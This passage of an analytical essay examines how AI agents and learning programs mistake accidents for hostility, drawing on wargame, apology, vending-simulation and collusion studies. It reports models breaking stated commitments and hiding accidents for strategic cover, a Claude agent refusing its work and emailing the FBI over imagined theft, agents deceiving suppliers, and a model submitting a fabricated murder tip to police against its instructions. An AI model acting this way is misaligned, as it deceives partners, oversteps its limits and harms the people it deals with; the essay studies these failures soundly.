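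The overshoot rates probably include accidents. In the game where GPT-5.2 chose 725, it had also announced 725, but Payne's account of that turn lists its action as 1,000. If the rates were calculated from the same figures, accidents were counted as broken announcements. The table estimates the share of overshoots that were accidents under both readings. It assumes that 7% of each model's actions were accidents, which is the tournament average, and that every accident produced an overshoot.

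| Model | Actions that exceeded the announcement | Accidental share if the rate includes accidents | Accidental share if it leaves them out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 24.2% | 29% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 17.8% | 39% | 28% |
| GPT-5.2 | 9.9% | 71% | 41% |

An opponent who treated every overshoot by Gemini or Claude as deliberate would therefore be right more often than not. GPT-5.2 is the only model whose overshoots may have been mostly accidental, and that is doubtful. In games without a deadline, it usually stayed below the nuclear level, and accidents couldn't happen there, so its true accident rate may have been lower than 7%. Both quotations that Payne uses as evidence of misreading are about Claude.

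Claude's pattern also looks deliberate. It exceeded its announcement in only 3% of actions worth less than 200, but in 70% of those between 200 and 500 and 60% of those above 500. In one game, it announced that it would move nuclear weapons forward (175) and then threatened to destroy cities (850). That is six rungs higher, and an accident can raise an action by at most three. An opponent who knew the rules could have used this limit to identify many deliberate overshoots. It could also have ruled out an accident whenever the final action was worth 125 or less.

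Other experiments suggest that language models often plan to break their word. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, asked three models for a private plan, then a public announcement and then an action, over ten rounds of six games. When a model departed from its announcement, it had usually stated the departure in its private plan, and in the conditions with the most deception it had done so more than 90% of the time. But the same model could be perfectly honest in one game and almost never keep its word in another, so a partner can't use its rate of deceit in one game to predict its rate in another.

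The models in Payne's games may still have made an attribution error, but two quotations can't establish that. Payne's records could answer part of the question, because the simulation selected at random which actions to escalate. Among turns where models chose the same action at the same level of risk, one could compare the opponent's next move after an accident with its next move when there was no accident. The difference would show how much accidents provoke opponents. Opponents de-escalated only 25% of the time after nuclear-level actions in general, but Payne gives no separate figure for accidents.

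Even this comparison wouldn't show whether opponents mistook the accident for a deliberate act, since an opponent might respond forcefully to a nuclear strike it knew was a mistake. To test this, researchers would have to tell some opponents truthfully that the move was an accident and tell others nothing. Rand and colleagues ran an equivalent experiment with people and found that revealing intentions sharply reduced defection.

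### Random errors in games between newer models

Payne's games mix accidents with deadlines, threats and bluffing. A repeated prisoner's dilemma in which a computer randomly flips some of the models' moves would be a cleaner test, but recent studies of language models tend to leave out the flips. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025) used 5% noise, but only in artificial games generated to train a program to recognise strategies such as tit-for-tat. The games the language models played had no imposed errors.

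Some models cooperate steadily in games without errors. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with messages between the players, *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026) found average cooperation rates of 89% to 95% through round 15, counting only valid responses. This is a good baseline for a noise experiment, because any run of retaliation after a flipped move would stand out. But it doesn't show whether cooperation would survive a flipped move, since two tit-for-tat players also cooperate perfectly until the first accident.

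Language models may add some noise of their own. *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (2026) found that in 7% to 21% of rounds, a model's move differed from that of the simple strategy it most resembled. Two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano, were at the top of the range. The paper treats these differences as an estimate of execution noise. If that is right, the usual 5% noise rate is too low for simulations meant to resemble these models. However, a departure from tit-for-tat, for example, could just as well be a sensible move in a strategy that the paper didn't include in its comparison.

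It is hard to define an accident when a language model defects unexpectedly, because there is no separate intended move to compare the defection with. When a computer flips a person's move, the intended move is on record. Shi and colleagues asked for a private plan first, which gives the experimenter a basis for comparison. A defection that contradicts the plan might be a slip, though the model may also have changed its plan.

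Software can also make a fault look like a betrayal. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) explains in an appendix that, in its ten-round games, the simulation asks a model again if it can't interpret the first reply. If the second attempt fails too, the simulation plays a defection on the model's behalf. Against tit-for-tat, that defection is enough to start retaliation, and a researcher who looks only at the moves could mistake a formatting problem for aggression.

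How a model would respond to such a move may depend on whether it can make sense of its opponent. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) used a model's written reasoning to follow its changing beliefs about its opponent. The model sometimes, but not always, identified tit-for-tat. It also had trouble identifying an opponent that moved at random, and tended to defect against it. This isn't necessarily a mistake, because a random player never rewards cooperation and defection is the best reply. But a cooperative partner with frequent accidents can also look random. If a model gives up on partners it can't classify, accidents could end cooperation even when the model hasn't decided that the partner is hostile. The paper's games against a random opponent don't test this, because that opponent wasn't trying to cooperate.

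### Why nobody confessed

In Payne's games, the side that had an accident knew about it at once, and the instructions prompted it to consider telling the opponent. No model ever explicitly told its opponent about an accident.

Some of the models' private notes suggest a reason for not confessing to an accident. GPT-5.2 wrote that its accident had opened a "'madman' window", because the opponent might now expect it to escalate unpredictably. Claude wrote that an accident might "provide cover" for a deliberate nuclear move. Gemini, playing a copy of itself, wrote that it expected its opponent to overestimate its appetite for risk and planned to use this to hold on to territory. A confession would have removed these advantages. Payne also considers that the models may just be limited in how they communicate. The notes favour the strategic explanation, at least in the games they come from, but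 Payne doesn't report how many of the 46 accidents led to reasoning like this.

A confession would also have come too late to affect the opponent's first response. If state A has an accident in turn 6, state B sees the result before it chooses its action for turn 7. A can first explain the accident in its public statement in turn 7, which B doesn't see until it is choosing for turn 8. The explanation could at best have prevented a second round of retaliation. Contrite tit-for-tat does this by accepting one punishment without hitting back, and Payne's models could have done the same, since they knew about their own accidents.

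B might not have believed that the overshoot was an accident, because a state that regularly exceeds its announcements on purpose could make the same claim each time. A could have supported the claim with a concession, since the ladder included eight conciliatory actions, from a symbolic gesture to full surrender. No model ever chose one in 21 games, even after an accident.

### Why an apology has to cost something

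By Bayes' rule, if an honest player and a cheat are equally likely to apologise after defecting, an apology alone does not change the odds that the player is cheating. Requiring a player to give up some of its payoff to apologise can make the apology informative, because the same loss affects an honest player and a cheat differently.

Take the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which mutual cooperation earns each player 3 points and a lone defector earns 5. Suppose that an apology costs *c* points and the other player always accepts it. A cheat could defect and apologise in every round, earning 5 − *c* each time instead of the 3 points from cooperating. This stops being worthwhile when

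5 − *c* < 3, which means *c* > 2

Unlike a cheat, a player that defected by accident can't go back and cooperate, so it must either apologise or accept a feud. Two tit-for-tat players who take turns defecting earn 5 and 0 alternately, an average of 2.5, which is half a point per round less than they would earn by cooperating. If noise flips 1% of each player's moves, about 50 rounds pass before another accident disturbs the pattern, and by then each player has lost about 25 points. Giving up 3 points to apologise is therefore worthwhile for this player, but not for the cheat. If apologising meant giving up only 1 point, both would do it, and the partner would forgive deliberate defections along with accidents.

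An apology can also require giving up too many points. If only four rounds remain, the feud will lose the player just 2 points, so even an honest player does better to say nothing and keep the 3 points an apology would take. Apologies that require giving up points therefore work best in long relationships.

*From Apology to Action* (Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues, 2026) relates its experiments to earlier research on apology and forgiveness. It cites evolutionary models, including one by Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues (2015), in which apology and forgiveness help to resolve failures in ongoing agreements. It also cites an experiment by Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in which people considered an apology more sincere when it cost the apologiser more.

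### Apologies between language models

Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether language models apologise and whether they then behave better. They used four models newer than Payne's: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Mistral Large 3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model played a copy of itself. The researchers told both copies how the last round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended, rather than having them play it. Both then decided whether to apologise, saw each other's decision and message, and chose their next move. In one experiment, apologising carried no penalty. In another, an apologising model could also take over some of its opponent's penalty points.

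When apologies were free, GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised after nearly all of their own defections and seldom when they had cooperated. Mistral apologised almost every time it had been the victim of a defection. Claude fell in between, and under the harshest of the three sets of payoffs it sometimes apologised even after both players had cooperated.

Apologies did not reliably predict whether the two sides would then cooperate. After apologising for exploiting a cooperative partner, GPT-5.5 cooperated 96% of the time and Gemini 99%, but their partners cooperated only 66% and 46% of the time. Claude cooperated in 73% of these cases, compared with 41% when it hadn't apologised. Mistral cooperated in about half, and its partner in only a fifth. In the 30 trials where Mistral had been exploited and had no earlier history, both sides apologised and then defected every time.

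Results were equally mixed when models could pay compensation. The table covers cases in which the apologising model had exploited a cooperative partner. All four models apologised in all 30 trials, so they differed only in whether they paid.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average payment | Both cooperated next after compensation | Both cooperated next after words alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
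| GPT-5.5 | 29 of 30 | 4.4 points | 29 of 29 | Only one trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 of 30 | 5.0 points | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 of 30 | 3.7 points | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 of 30 | 3.5 points | 1 of 30 | No trials |

Gemini's results match what the theory of costly apologies predicts. It cooperated after every apology, paid or unpaid, but its partner usually reciprocated only when Gemini had paid. The payment may not have been the cause, because Gemini chose when to pay and its messages also differed. In one unpaid apology, it explained that it could not "take on extra penalty points now", which may have put the partner off more than silence would have. Claude's results show the opposite pattern, with less cooperation after a paid apology than after an unpaid one.

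The transfers were also less of a sacrifice than they appear. Exploiting a partner saved 2 penalty points compared with mutual cooperation in two of the three sets of payoffs, and 5 points in the harshest. The average transfers were large enough to cancel the gain in the first two, but the researchers had dictated the earlier round, so the model had never chosen to take that gain. The experiment ended after the next move and the transferred points had no further effect on anyone's payoff, so a model that understood this could offer compensation without really losing anything.

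Some of the broken promises may have been misunderstandings. The game called defection Option A and cooperation Option B. In one exchange, Claude suggested that both players "cooperate with OptionA", and both then defected. In the compensation experiment, after being exploited, Mistral proposed in all 30 trials that both players choose Option A next. It chose Option A every time, while 21 of its partners chose Option B and were exploited. A partner could reasonably have seen this as deception, since Mistral had also talked of rebuilding trust. Yet Ufeoshi and colleagues can't tell whether Mistral was manipulating its partner or had mixed up the two options. If it had mixed them up, the cause was a fault, and explaining the labels again might have helped more than retaliating.

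These experiments don't show whether a model would admit to an accident. The prompts told each model which option it "chose", so it had no hidden accident to reveal, and its opponent already knew who had defected. That may be why GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so readily while Payne's models kept quiet. Apologising for a known defection reveals nothing new, but Payne's models would have had to reveal private information in a contest they were trying to win. The two studies also used different versions of the models, so comparing them can't show which of these differences matters.

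### A forced betrayal and a concession

A player can also make amends without saying anything. Yao, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games*, tested this in a game where two producers choose how much to sell. The more they sell in total, the lower the price. If one sells *x* and the other sells *y*, the first earns

*x* × (15 − *x* − *y*)

The two earn the most in total, about 28.1 each, if both sell 3.75. But each is then tempted to sell more. When both respond selfishly to each other, each sells 5 and earns 25.

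Two agents based on Google's Gemini Pro each started with a quantity of 5 and lowered it to 3.75 by the fifth round. The researchers then took control of one agent and raised its quantity to 5.625, the most profitable way to exploit a partner selling 3.75. The other agent raised its quantity to 5. In the next round, the researchers cut the first agent's quantity to 2.5, and the other agent immediately returned to 3.75.

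Yao and colleagues call the cut an apology, and it meets the condition for a believable one, because an agent that made such a cut after every betrayal would lose more than it gained by cheating. Exploiting a cooperative partner would have gained the first agent about 3.5 points. When it sold 2.5 while its partner sold 3.75, it earned 21.9 points, about 6.3 fewer than under mutual cooperation.

The retaliation was mild. The most profitable response to sales of 5.625 was to sell about 4.7, so an agent with no interest in punishment would have sold that much. By selling 5, the agent lost only about 0.1 points. Most of the increase could therefore be ordinary self-interest, and the increase was no larger than the betrayal that prompted it.

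There are reasons to be careful with this result. The agents supposedly moved at the same time, but Yao and colleagues place the retaliation in the same round as the betrayal, and the return to cooperation in the same round as the concession. They don't explain how the agent could have seen either move before responding. They also describe only one sequence of events and don't say how often they repeated it. And the agents may have been told to behave this way. In the prompt the researchers reproduce for cooperative play in a related game, they tell each agent to match a partner's low bid and to punish exploitation in the next round. If they used a similar prompt here, the agents were following instructions when they retaliated and forgave.

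The researchers decided to make the concession, so the test doesn't show whether a language model would offer one after its own accident. The second agent wasn't told whether the betrayal had been deliberate, yet it resumed cooperation as soon as its partner gave up some profit. This suggests that a victim may not need to decide whether its partner was to blame before cooperating again.

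## What do language-model agents do when they take an ordinary error for wrongdoing?

Payne's models had real rivals, so some suspicion was reasonable. But language models have also accused people of crimes when the worst that had happened was a late delivery. The best-documented cases come from *Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025), which tested whether the models of early 2025 could run a simple business for months. Backlund and Petersson work at Andon Labs, a company that studies how AI agents behave when they run businesses.

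Each model managed a simulated vending machine, starting with $500 and paying a fee of $2 a day. It ordered goods by email from wholesalers, and another language model wrote the wholesalers' replies. The goods reached a storage room a few days after the order. The model had to instruct a second program, called the sub-agent, to do physical work such as moving goods into the machine. A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the model failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row.

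Most failures began when the model assumed that goods had already arrived on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation. It told the sub-agent to stock the machine, but the delivery came later that day, so the sub-agent reported an error. This was a fault caused by the model's own misunderstanding, and the model only had to wait a few hours and try again.

### From a late delivery to the FBI

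In its shortest run, which lasted about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from this error to reporting a crime.

| What happened | True cause | What Sonnet believed | What Sonnet did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sub-agent could not stock the machine | The goods had not arrived | The system had failed | Looked for a support team that didn't exist, then wrote to an "Executive Team" |
| The machine sold nothing | It was empty | Ten days without sales would end the business | Announced that the business was closing |
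| The $2 fee continued | The business was still open | Somebody was taking money from a closed account | Complained to "All Departments", then wrote to the FBI about a "cyber financial crime" |
| A message told it to continue | The simulation sends this reminder whenever the model doesn't use a tool | Somebody was interfering with a crime scene | Refused to work and recorded the reminders as possible crimes |

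Sonnet had also misunderstood the rules. The run would have ended only after ten days of unpaid fees, and the $476 that Sonnet said was "under attack" would have paid the fee for another 238 days. It said $24 had already been stolen. The two sums add up to the $500 it started with, which suggests Sonnet counted every fee as theft, even those from before it closed the business.

Sonnet at first suspected a fault rather than an adversary. It appealed to the executives and announced the closure before it accused anyone of stealing. Its false suspicion of theft can therefore explain the message to the FBI but not the earlier steps, which came from a mistaken belief that the business was about to fail.

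This message was written in a simulation and never reached the FBI, though it later became famous as something that happened in Project Vend, a real shop that Anthropic and Andon Labs set up in Anthropic's offices. CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test* tells the story in a report about the shop, but says the incident happened in a simulation before the shop opened and that no email was sent. The passages it quotes match the Vending-Bench paper word for word, and the shop began with a later model, Claude Sonnet 3.7.

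### From thirty days' notice to one second

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a smaller model, suspected a person from the start. It had ordered $272.50 of goods from a simulated supplier named Adrian Everett.

| What happened | True cause | What Haiku believed | What Haiku did |
|---|---|---|---|
| The goods were missing when Haiku checked its inventory | It had checked before they arrived | The supplier had taken the money and sent nothing | Threatened legal action in 30 days |
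| The daily fees went on and no refund came | The goods had arrived, but Haiku never checked again | The supplier was being "deliberately evasive" | Wrote every day with shorter deadlines, down to one second |
| The fees used up its money | It was selling nothing | The supplier had destroyed the business on purpose | Told the sub-agent to prepare a lawsuit and a press campaign |

By the 77th day, Haiku was demanding $30,926.50, about 113 times the price of the order. The demand consisted of the refund, $154 for 77 daily fees and at least $30,500 for "total business destruction". By the 124th day, Haiku's estimate of the damages had reached $54,520.50.

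This is clearly escalation, although the threats had little force. The sub-agent could stock the machine, collect cash, set prices and list the machine's contents, but it could not file a lawsuit. Haiku had a tool for checking storage, and using it once more would have shown that the supplier had done what he agreed to do.

### Why the two models didn't stop

Backlund and Petersson document the sequence of events but don't test why it continued. The most plausible explanation is that the models didn't recheck their first belief. The paper shows this directly for Haiku, which looked at its inventory only once.

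A second check would have been unusually informative. Suppose that after the first check Haiku had assigned equal probabilities to cheating and late delivery. If the supplier was honest, there might be a 95% chance of finding the goods a day later, and if he had cheated, there would be no chance of finding them. Finding the goods would therefore clear him, while not finding them would raise the probability of cheating from 50% to about 95% (0.5 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05)).

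Haiku treated the daily fees as further evidence against the supplier. The machine's owner pays the fee whether or not the supplier is honest, so after 77 fees Haiku had no more reason to suspect him than it had after its only check. Sonnet similarly mistook the fee for a sign of crime, although the fee was certain to continue while the business was open.

It may also have mattered that nobody corrected the models, but this is an interpretation, and it fits Sonnet better than Haiku. The simulation answered only emails to real wholesalers' addresses, so Sonnet's imaginary support team had no way to reply. The only message Sonnet kept receiving was an instruction to continue its mission, with no explanation of what had gone wrong. Haiku must have received some reply from its supplier to call it evasive. The simulation also emails the agent when goods reach storage, so Haiku probably had the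 information it needed and either missed it or didn't connect it with the dispute.

The models may also have treated their own messages as evidence. Each model could see only the most recent 30,000 tokens of its history (a token is a word or part of a word), and in Haiku's runs this window filled up after 32 days on average. By day 77, the original order and the inventory check had therefore probably dropped out of view, while recent threats and complaints remained. A model that reads page after page of its own accusations may well assume the crime happened and write another accusation.

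Forgetting can't explain how the trouble began, because Haiku's sales stopped after eight days on average, long before the window was full. The researchers gave another model, GPT-4o mini, windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with the larger ones. A limited memory may have made Haiku's mistake harder to undo, but more memory would not necessarily have helped.

### The same error without an accusation

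Other models made the same mistake about deliveries but blamed nobody. In its worst run, OpenAI's o3-mini tried to find someone who could resolve the problem, and later began typing out the names of its tools instead of using them. It did this for about 1,300 messages. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro gave up because it thought it had only a few dollars left, when it still had about half of its starting money.

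Claude 3.5 Sonnet made a different misattribution in its second-shortest run. It didn't understand how to stock the machine and blamed the poor sales on a bad location. It looked into permits for a new site and arranged meetings with vendors, which wasted effort but led to no conflict.

One model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, recovered after it had declared that its business had failed and complained about its existence for hundreds of messages. It eventually noticed that an email about its delivery was dated after its attempt to stock the machine, which is the kind of evidence that distinguishes a late delivery from a missing one. It worked out that the goods had since arrived, told the sub-agent to try again and made some sales.

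Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times and don't report how many runs ended in accusations, so we can't tell from their results how common such accusations were. They also didn't vary what the models believed about the cause. As with the accidents in Payne's games, a proper test would tell some copies of a model the true cause (here, that the goods would arrive that afternoon) and tell the others nothing.

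The closest the researchers came to an experiment was removing the daily fee for GPT-4o mini. The model sold no more than before and tended to get stuck waiting for the next day, so a model can stall even when it isn't being charged. The researchers did not repeat the test with Sonnet or Haiku, so it doesn't show whether those two would have accused anyone without the fee.

### Suspicion in a real shop

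In the simulation, hardly anyone could contradict the models. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes a case where people did. For about a month in 2025, Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office under the name Claudius, and Andon Labs' staff restocked the shelves.

On 31 March, Claudius invented a conversation about restocking with a Sarah at Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed out that no such person existed, Claudius threatened to find "alternative options for restocking services" and claimed to have signed its contract in person at the home address of the Simpsons, the cartoon family. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in a blue blazer and a red tie. When they objected that a language model can't wear clothes, Claudius tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team.

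A correction can make things worse if the agent gives its own record more weight than the word of the person correcting it. The employee was right about Sarah, but Claudius took the denial as a sign that something was wrong with Andon Labs. Story and colleagues' model of fixed bad impressions behaves similarly when it rejects accurate information about someone's circumstances.

Claudius calmed down after noticing that it was April Fool's Day. Its notes described a meeting in which the security team explained that someone had, as a joke, modified it to believe it was human. The meeting never happened, so Claudius recovered by adopting another false belief. Anthropic doesn't know what set off the episode or why it ended.

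Claudius had some grounds for suspicion. Andon Labs, which restocked the shop, was also secretly playing the wholesalers, and Claudius had discovered that it was talking to people through Slack, a workplace chat service, although its instructions said email. Claudius was right that the set-up involved some deception but wrong about what it was. The consequences were slight because the shop's email tool couldn't send real messages and, according to Anthropic, the suspicion of Andon Labs was short-lived.

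### Dramatic language without an enemy

The threats to the supplier may partly reflect a habit of grandiose writing that has little to do with suspicion. Andon Labs' *Safety Report* (2025), which covers seven real vending machines run by language models, documents how the models' language tended to become more and more grandiose as they talked to themselves and to each other. In one case, customers wanted refunds, and Andon Labs' staff, who handled these by hand, did not respond for a while. After about half an hour, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4, acting as the business's chief executive, wrote of a "nuclear payment apocalypse" and created many useless notes and tasks.

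The wording closely resembles Haiku's plans for "nuclear" legal action, but this agent complained of a blocked payment system and didn't accuse the staff of trying to harm it. Andon Labs saw no attempts to seize power, despite the language. It warns that in extreme cases the agents' sense of urgency stopped them from using their tools efficiently, and that such language could lead to dangerous misunderstandings.

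Agents' messages also became more extreme when the news was good. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an account of the shop's second phase, describes nights when Claudius and its AI chief executive congratulated each other for hours, ending with messages about "eternal transcendence". Haiku's threats may have escalated partly because each message imitated the last one and went a little further, whatever the subject. The Vending-Bench results can't distinguish this explanation from growing anger at the supplier or growing confidence in his guilt.

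The second phase used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. When an employee claimed to have seen people taking items without paying, Claudius, without checking the report, asked what was missing so it could message the thieves and demand payment, although nobody knew who they were. It then offered the employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, below California's minimum wage. Claudius backed down when a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire anyone.

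Anthropic found that one of the most useful changes was making Claudius follow procedures, such as checking prices and delivery times with its research tools before quoting them. Firmer instructions also helped stop the overnight conversations. Anthropic did not test whether procedures reduce false accusations, but a rule requiring agents to check their inventory before complaining about a delivery would have caught Haiku's mistake on the first day.

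### What newer models do

Newer models run the simulated business much better. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a harder version that lasts a full year, reports that the best ones keep using their tools at a steady rate throughout, with no sign of the decline that eventually affected every model in 2025. GPT-6 Astra ended the year with an average of $15,515. Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page.

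The new version also makes attribution harder. Some suppliers now try to cheat the agent, for instance by advertising one deal and delivering another, while honest suppliers' deliveries can be late. Failing to spot a cheat and wrongly suspecting an honest supplier can both cost the agent money. The benchmark scores only the final bank balance, so a high score suggests that a model's mistakes about suppliers weren't ruinous but doesn't show how often it made them.

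With the latest models, Andon Labs has been more concerned about the agents' own honesty. Its *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that all three models deceived suppliers. In one run, Claude Opus 5.5 quoted its previous distributor's prices to a new supplier but understated what it had really paid by about a fifth. GPT-6 Sol kept goods that it had never paid for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes that it should hide duplicate shipments.

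To reach this verdict, Andon Labs had to tell deception from faults, because models often misremember prices. It counts a false statement as a lie only if the true figure was in the model's context window at the time, or if the model's reasoning shows that it made the number up deliberately. This is a good rule, but an ordinary supplier can't apply it, because they see only the agent's email and not its memory or reasoning.

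Other research has measured how often agents break down, without asking whether they blame anyone. Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, ran ten openly available models through 396 programming, research and document tasks. They describe a "meltdown" as a change from coherent work to behaviour such as looping, self-contradiction or inventing the results of tools. To detect it automatically, they look at the last five tool calls and calculate

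H = −(the sum over tools of p × log p)

where p is the share of those calls that went to each tool. H is 0 if all five calls used the same tool and about 1.6 if they used five different ones. A meltdown begins when H is above a set threshold and has also risen sharply. The strongest models had the highest rates, up to 19%, which Khanal and colleagues put down to their more ambitious strategies.

We can learn little about false accusations from these figures. An agent that alternates between sending a threatening email and waiting a day uses its tools very regularly. With three emails and two waits in the last five calls, H is only about 0.67, and it stays near that level from day to day. The measure would therefore probably miss a campaign like Haiku's, and it could flag a confused agent that had accused nobody.

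### Accusations that reached real people

A Claude model submitted a false homicide tip through a real Philadelphia police website, according to Reuters' *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026). The model, Haiku 4.5, did so during automated testing (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Anthropic's Claude AI fabricates eyewitness account*). Its instructions prohibited entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, according to an AFP report quoted in Slashdot's *Claude Sent Police a Fake Murder Tip* (2026).

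Sonnet's FBI message and the Philadelphia murder case had different causes. Sonnet misread a genuine charge to its account and reported what it took to be a crime. The Philadelphia murder was a real unsolved case, but the model made up the eyewitness account. Teaching an agent to consider innocent explanations might have prevented Sonnet's report, but it would not stop an agent from inventing evidence.

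An agent can also judge a person correctly but act slowly. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna, an agent managing a shop in San Francisco, dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote, and acted only after somebody reminded it. Poor record-keeping, which in Haiku's case had helped to sustain a false accusation for months, here delayed a penalty for real lateness.

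## Can agents escalate without misattributing anything?

An agent can respond harshly without misjudging the cause. It may have correctly identified an attack, or it may punish an event it knows is nobody's fault. Economists worked out the second case in the 1980s while trying to explain why cartels have price wars.

### A price war when nobody cheated

*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) considers firms that have agreed to limit their sales to keep the price high. Each firm sees the market price but not what the others sold. A low price may mean that somebody sold more than its share, or only that customers bought less. The firms therefore choose a trigger price. If the market price falls below it, they all sell the larger, competitive quantity for a fixed time and then go back to limiting sales.

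This example uses the demand figures from *Algorithmic collusion with imperfect monitoring* (Calzolari, Calvano and colleagues, 2021). Two firms with no costs face an average price of 300 minus their total sales. If each sells 75, the price is 150 and each earns 11,250. If each instead considers only its own profit, each sells 100 and earns 10,000. If one firm keeps selling 75, the other maximizes its short-run profit by selling 112.5, which earns it 12,656.

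Suppose a firm can only keep the agreement or cheat in this way. Suppose also that the price falls below the trigger in 5% of months when both firms keep to 75 and in 45% of months when one cheats, and that a price war lasts five months. Two honest firms then have an average of 20 good months before each war, so each earns a long-run average of (20 × 11,250 + 5 × 10,000) ÷ 25 = 11,000 a month. Compared with this average, a war costs each firm 1,000 a month, or 5,000 in all.

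| What the firm sells | Profit this month | Chance of a price war | Expected loss from the war | Profit minus expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 11,250 | 5% | 250 | 11,000 |
| 112.5 | 12,656 | 45% | 2,250 | 10,406 |

The threat of a war makes cheating unprofitable. Without that threat, only the second column would matter, so each firm would cheat and both would earn 10,000.

Each firm can do this calculation for both itself and its rival. When the price falls, both therefore know that demand was weak and that nobody cheated, but they start the price war anyway. If they ignored this low price because nobody had cheated, they would have to ignore every low price, and cheating would become profitable. Once the war has begun, neither firm gains by being the only one to stop, because the most profitable reply to a rival that sells 100 is also to sell 100.

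The first section's threshold for responding implies that an agent certain there was no attack should never take countermeasures. But that threshold accounts only for the consequences of the present decision. The benefit of a price war comes earlier, in the months when the expectation of one leads the firms to keep their agreement. A price war isn't strictly retaliation, since nobody perceives a harmful act, and it isn't much of an escalation, because every month of it is equally severe.

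In the full model a firm can cheat by any amount, so the profit from selling one more unit has to balance the added risk of a price war. The firms usually have to accept somewhat lower profits in normal months to keep price wars short and rare. Green and Porter think American railways in the 1880s behaved roughly like this. Porter's estimates for their freight cartel correspond to about one price war a year, lasting around ten weeks. But price records can't show what the railway managers believed. Economists had traditionally attributed such price wars to a cartel breaking down or to an attack on a new competitor, either of which could cause a similar dip in prices.

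### Do learning programs acquire such punishments?

Calzolari and colleagues put two learning programs into this market to see what they would do without instructions. The programs used Q-learning, which keeps a table of the estimated long-run value of each action in each situation and updates one entry after every round. Demand was randomly either 290 or 310, and each program chose among 15 quantities from 70 to 105. Each program distinguished situations only by the last round's price. It had no variable for its rival's sales or for demand, so it could not attribute a low price to anything, rightly or wrongly.

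Each of the 1,000 sessions continued until neither program had changed its strategy for 100,000 rounds. The programs ended with 76% of the extra profit available from perfect collusion, or about 10,950 a round. When they could see each other's sales, under the same random demand, they reached 80%. In a noisier market, where demand varied from 250 to 350, they reached 72% without seeing each other's sales and 84% when they could see them. Three firms still reached 73%, and four reached 67%.

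On average, a program responded to a low price by selling more, whether the price was low because the researchers had forced its rival to cheat or because demand had dropped. Each program remembered only one price, so it couldn't track how long a price war had lasted. The war still ended, because both programs raised their sales by too little to keep the price that low. The next price was a little higher, so the next response was milder, and after several rounds the programs were back where they started. In the noisier market, they ignored small drops in price and responded only to large ones.

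Later work gives reasons to doubt that this is the punishment Green and Porter described, though it looks similar. In 2020 the same team had published a study of a simpler game, in which pricing programs could see each other's prices. When one program was forced to cut its price, its rival did the same, and then both prices recovered. Epivent and Lambin (2024), in *On algorithmic collusion and reward–punishment schemes*, found that price wars also followed price rises. Punishment doesn't easily explain that result, because a rival that raises its price has become more cooperative.

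*Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) trained 1,024 pairs of programs in the 2020 game, then stopped the learning to examine the finished strategies. Again, prices dropped after a forced cut and nearly always recovered. But in 914 of the pairs, prices eventually reached the same resting pattern from every starting point, so they would have recovered after any disturbance.

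They also tested whether the response would deter cheating. A single price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as the 2020 study had found. However, a program that planned the best series of moves against its partner's fixed strategy could have raised its profit by 17.5% on average. High prices lasted because neither program ever tried those moves. The threat of permanent punishment did not deter most programs either. When an opponent cooperated until its first betrayal and then punished forever, 77% of them undercut it within four rounds.

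Lopes de Moraes and De Losso did not study the game with noisy demand, so the fading price wars in that game may still be real deterrents. But as in the game they did study, much of the cooperation depended on the particular partner. When Calzolari and colleagues gave programs trained in the noisy game new partners, the gain from collusion fell from 75% to about 40%, although it recovered to more than 60% within a few thousand rounds of further learning. The programs show that an agent with no concept of blame can respond to a harmless event with a costly countermeasure, but whether that countermeasure works as a punishment is less certain.

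Other learned strategies also work without assigning blame. In the market studied by *Algorithmic and Human Collusion* (2025), the most successful programs learned win-stay, lose-shift, which repeats an action after a good result and changes it after a bad one. Programs can also cut prices when no rival has committed an offence. *Algorithmic Collusion under Observed Demand Shocks* (2025) found that programs which could see demand lowered their prices in booms, when undercutting is most tempting, and kept them relatively high in slumps. An observer who saw only prices might mistake this precaution for a price war.

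### A conflict that does begin with a mistake

Misattribution is essential to the model in *Cycles of Conflict* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2014). Two groups, A and B, take turns to act, and each turn falls to a new member who sees only how the other group's last act appeared. A peaceful act looks hostile with probability π, but a hostile act never looks peaceful. Each group also has a small probability, μ₀, of being truly aggressive, meaning it always attacks. Everyone else prefers peace if the other group is peaceful, but prefers to fight if the other group fights.

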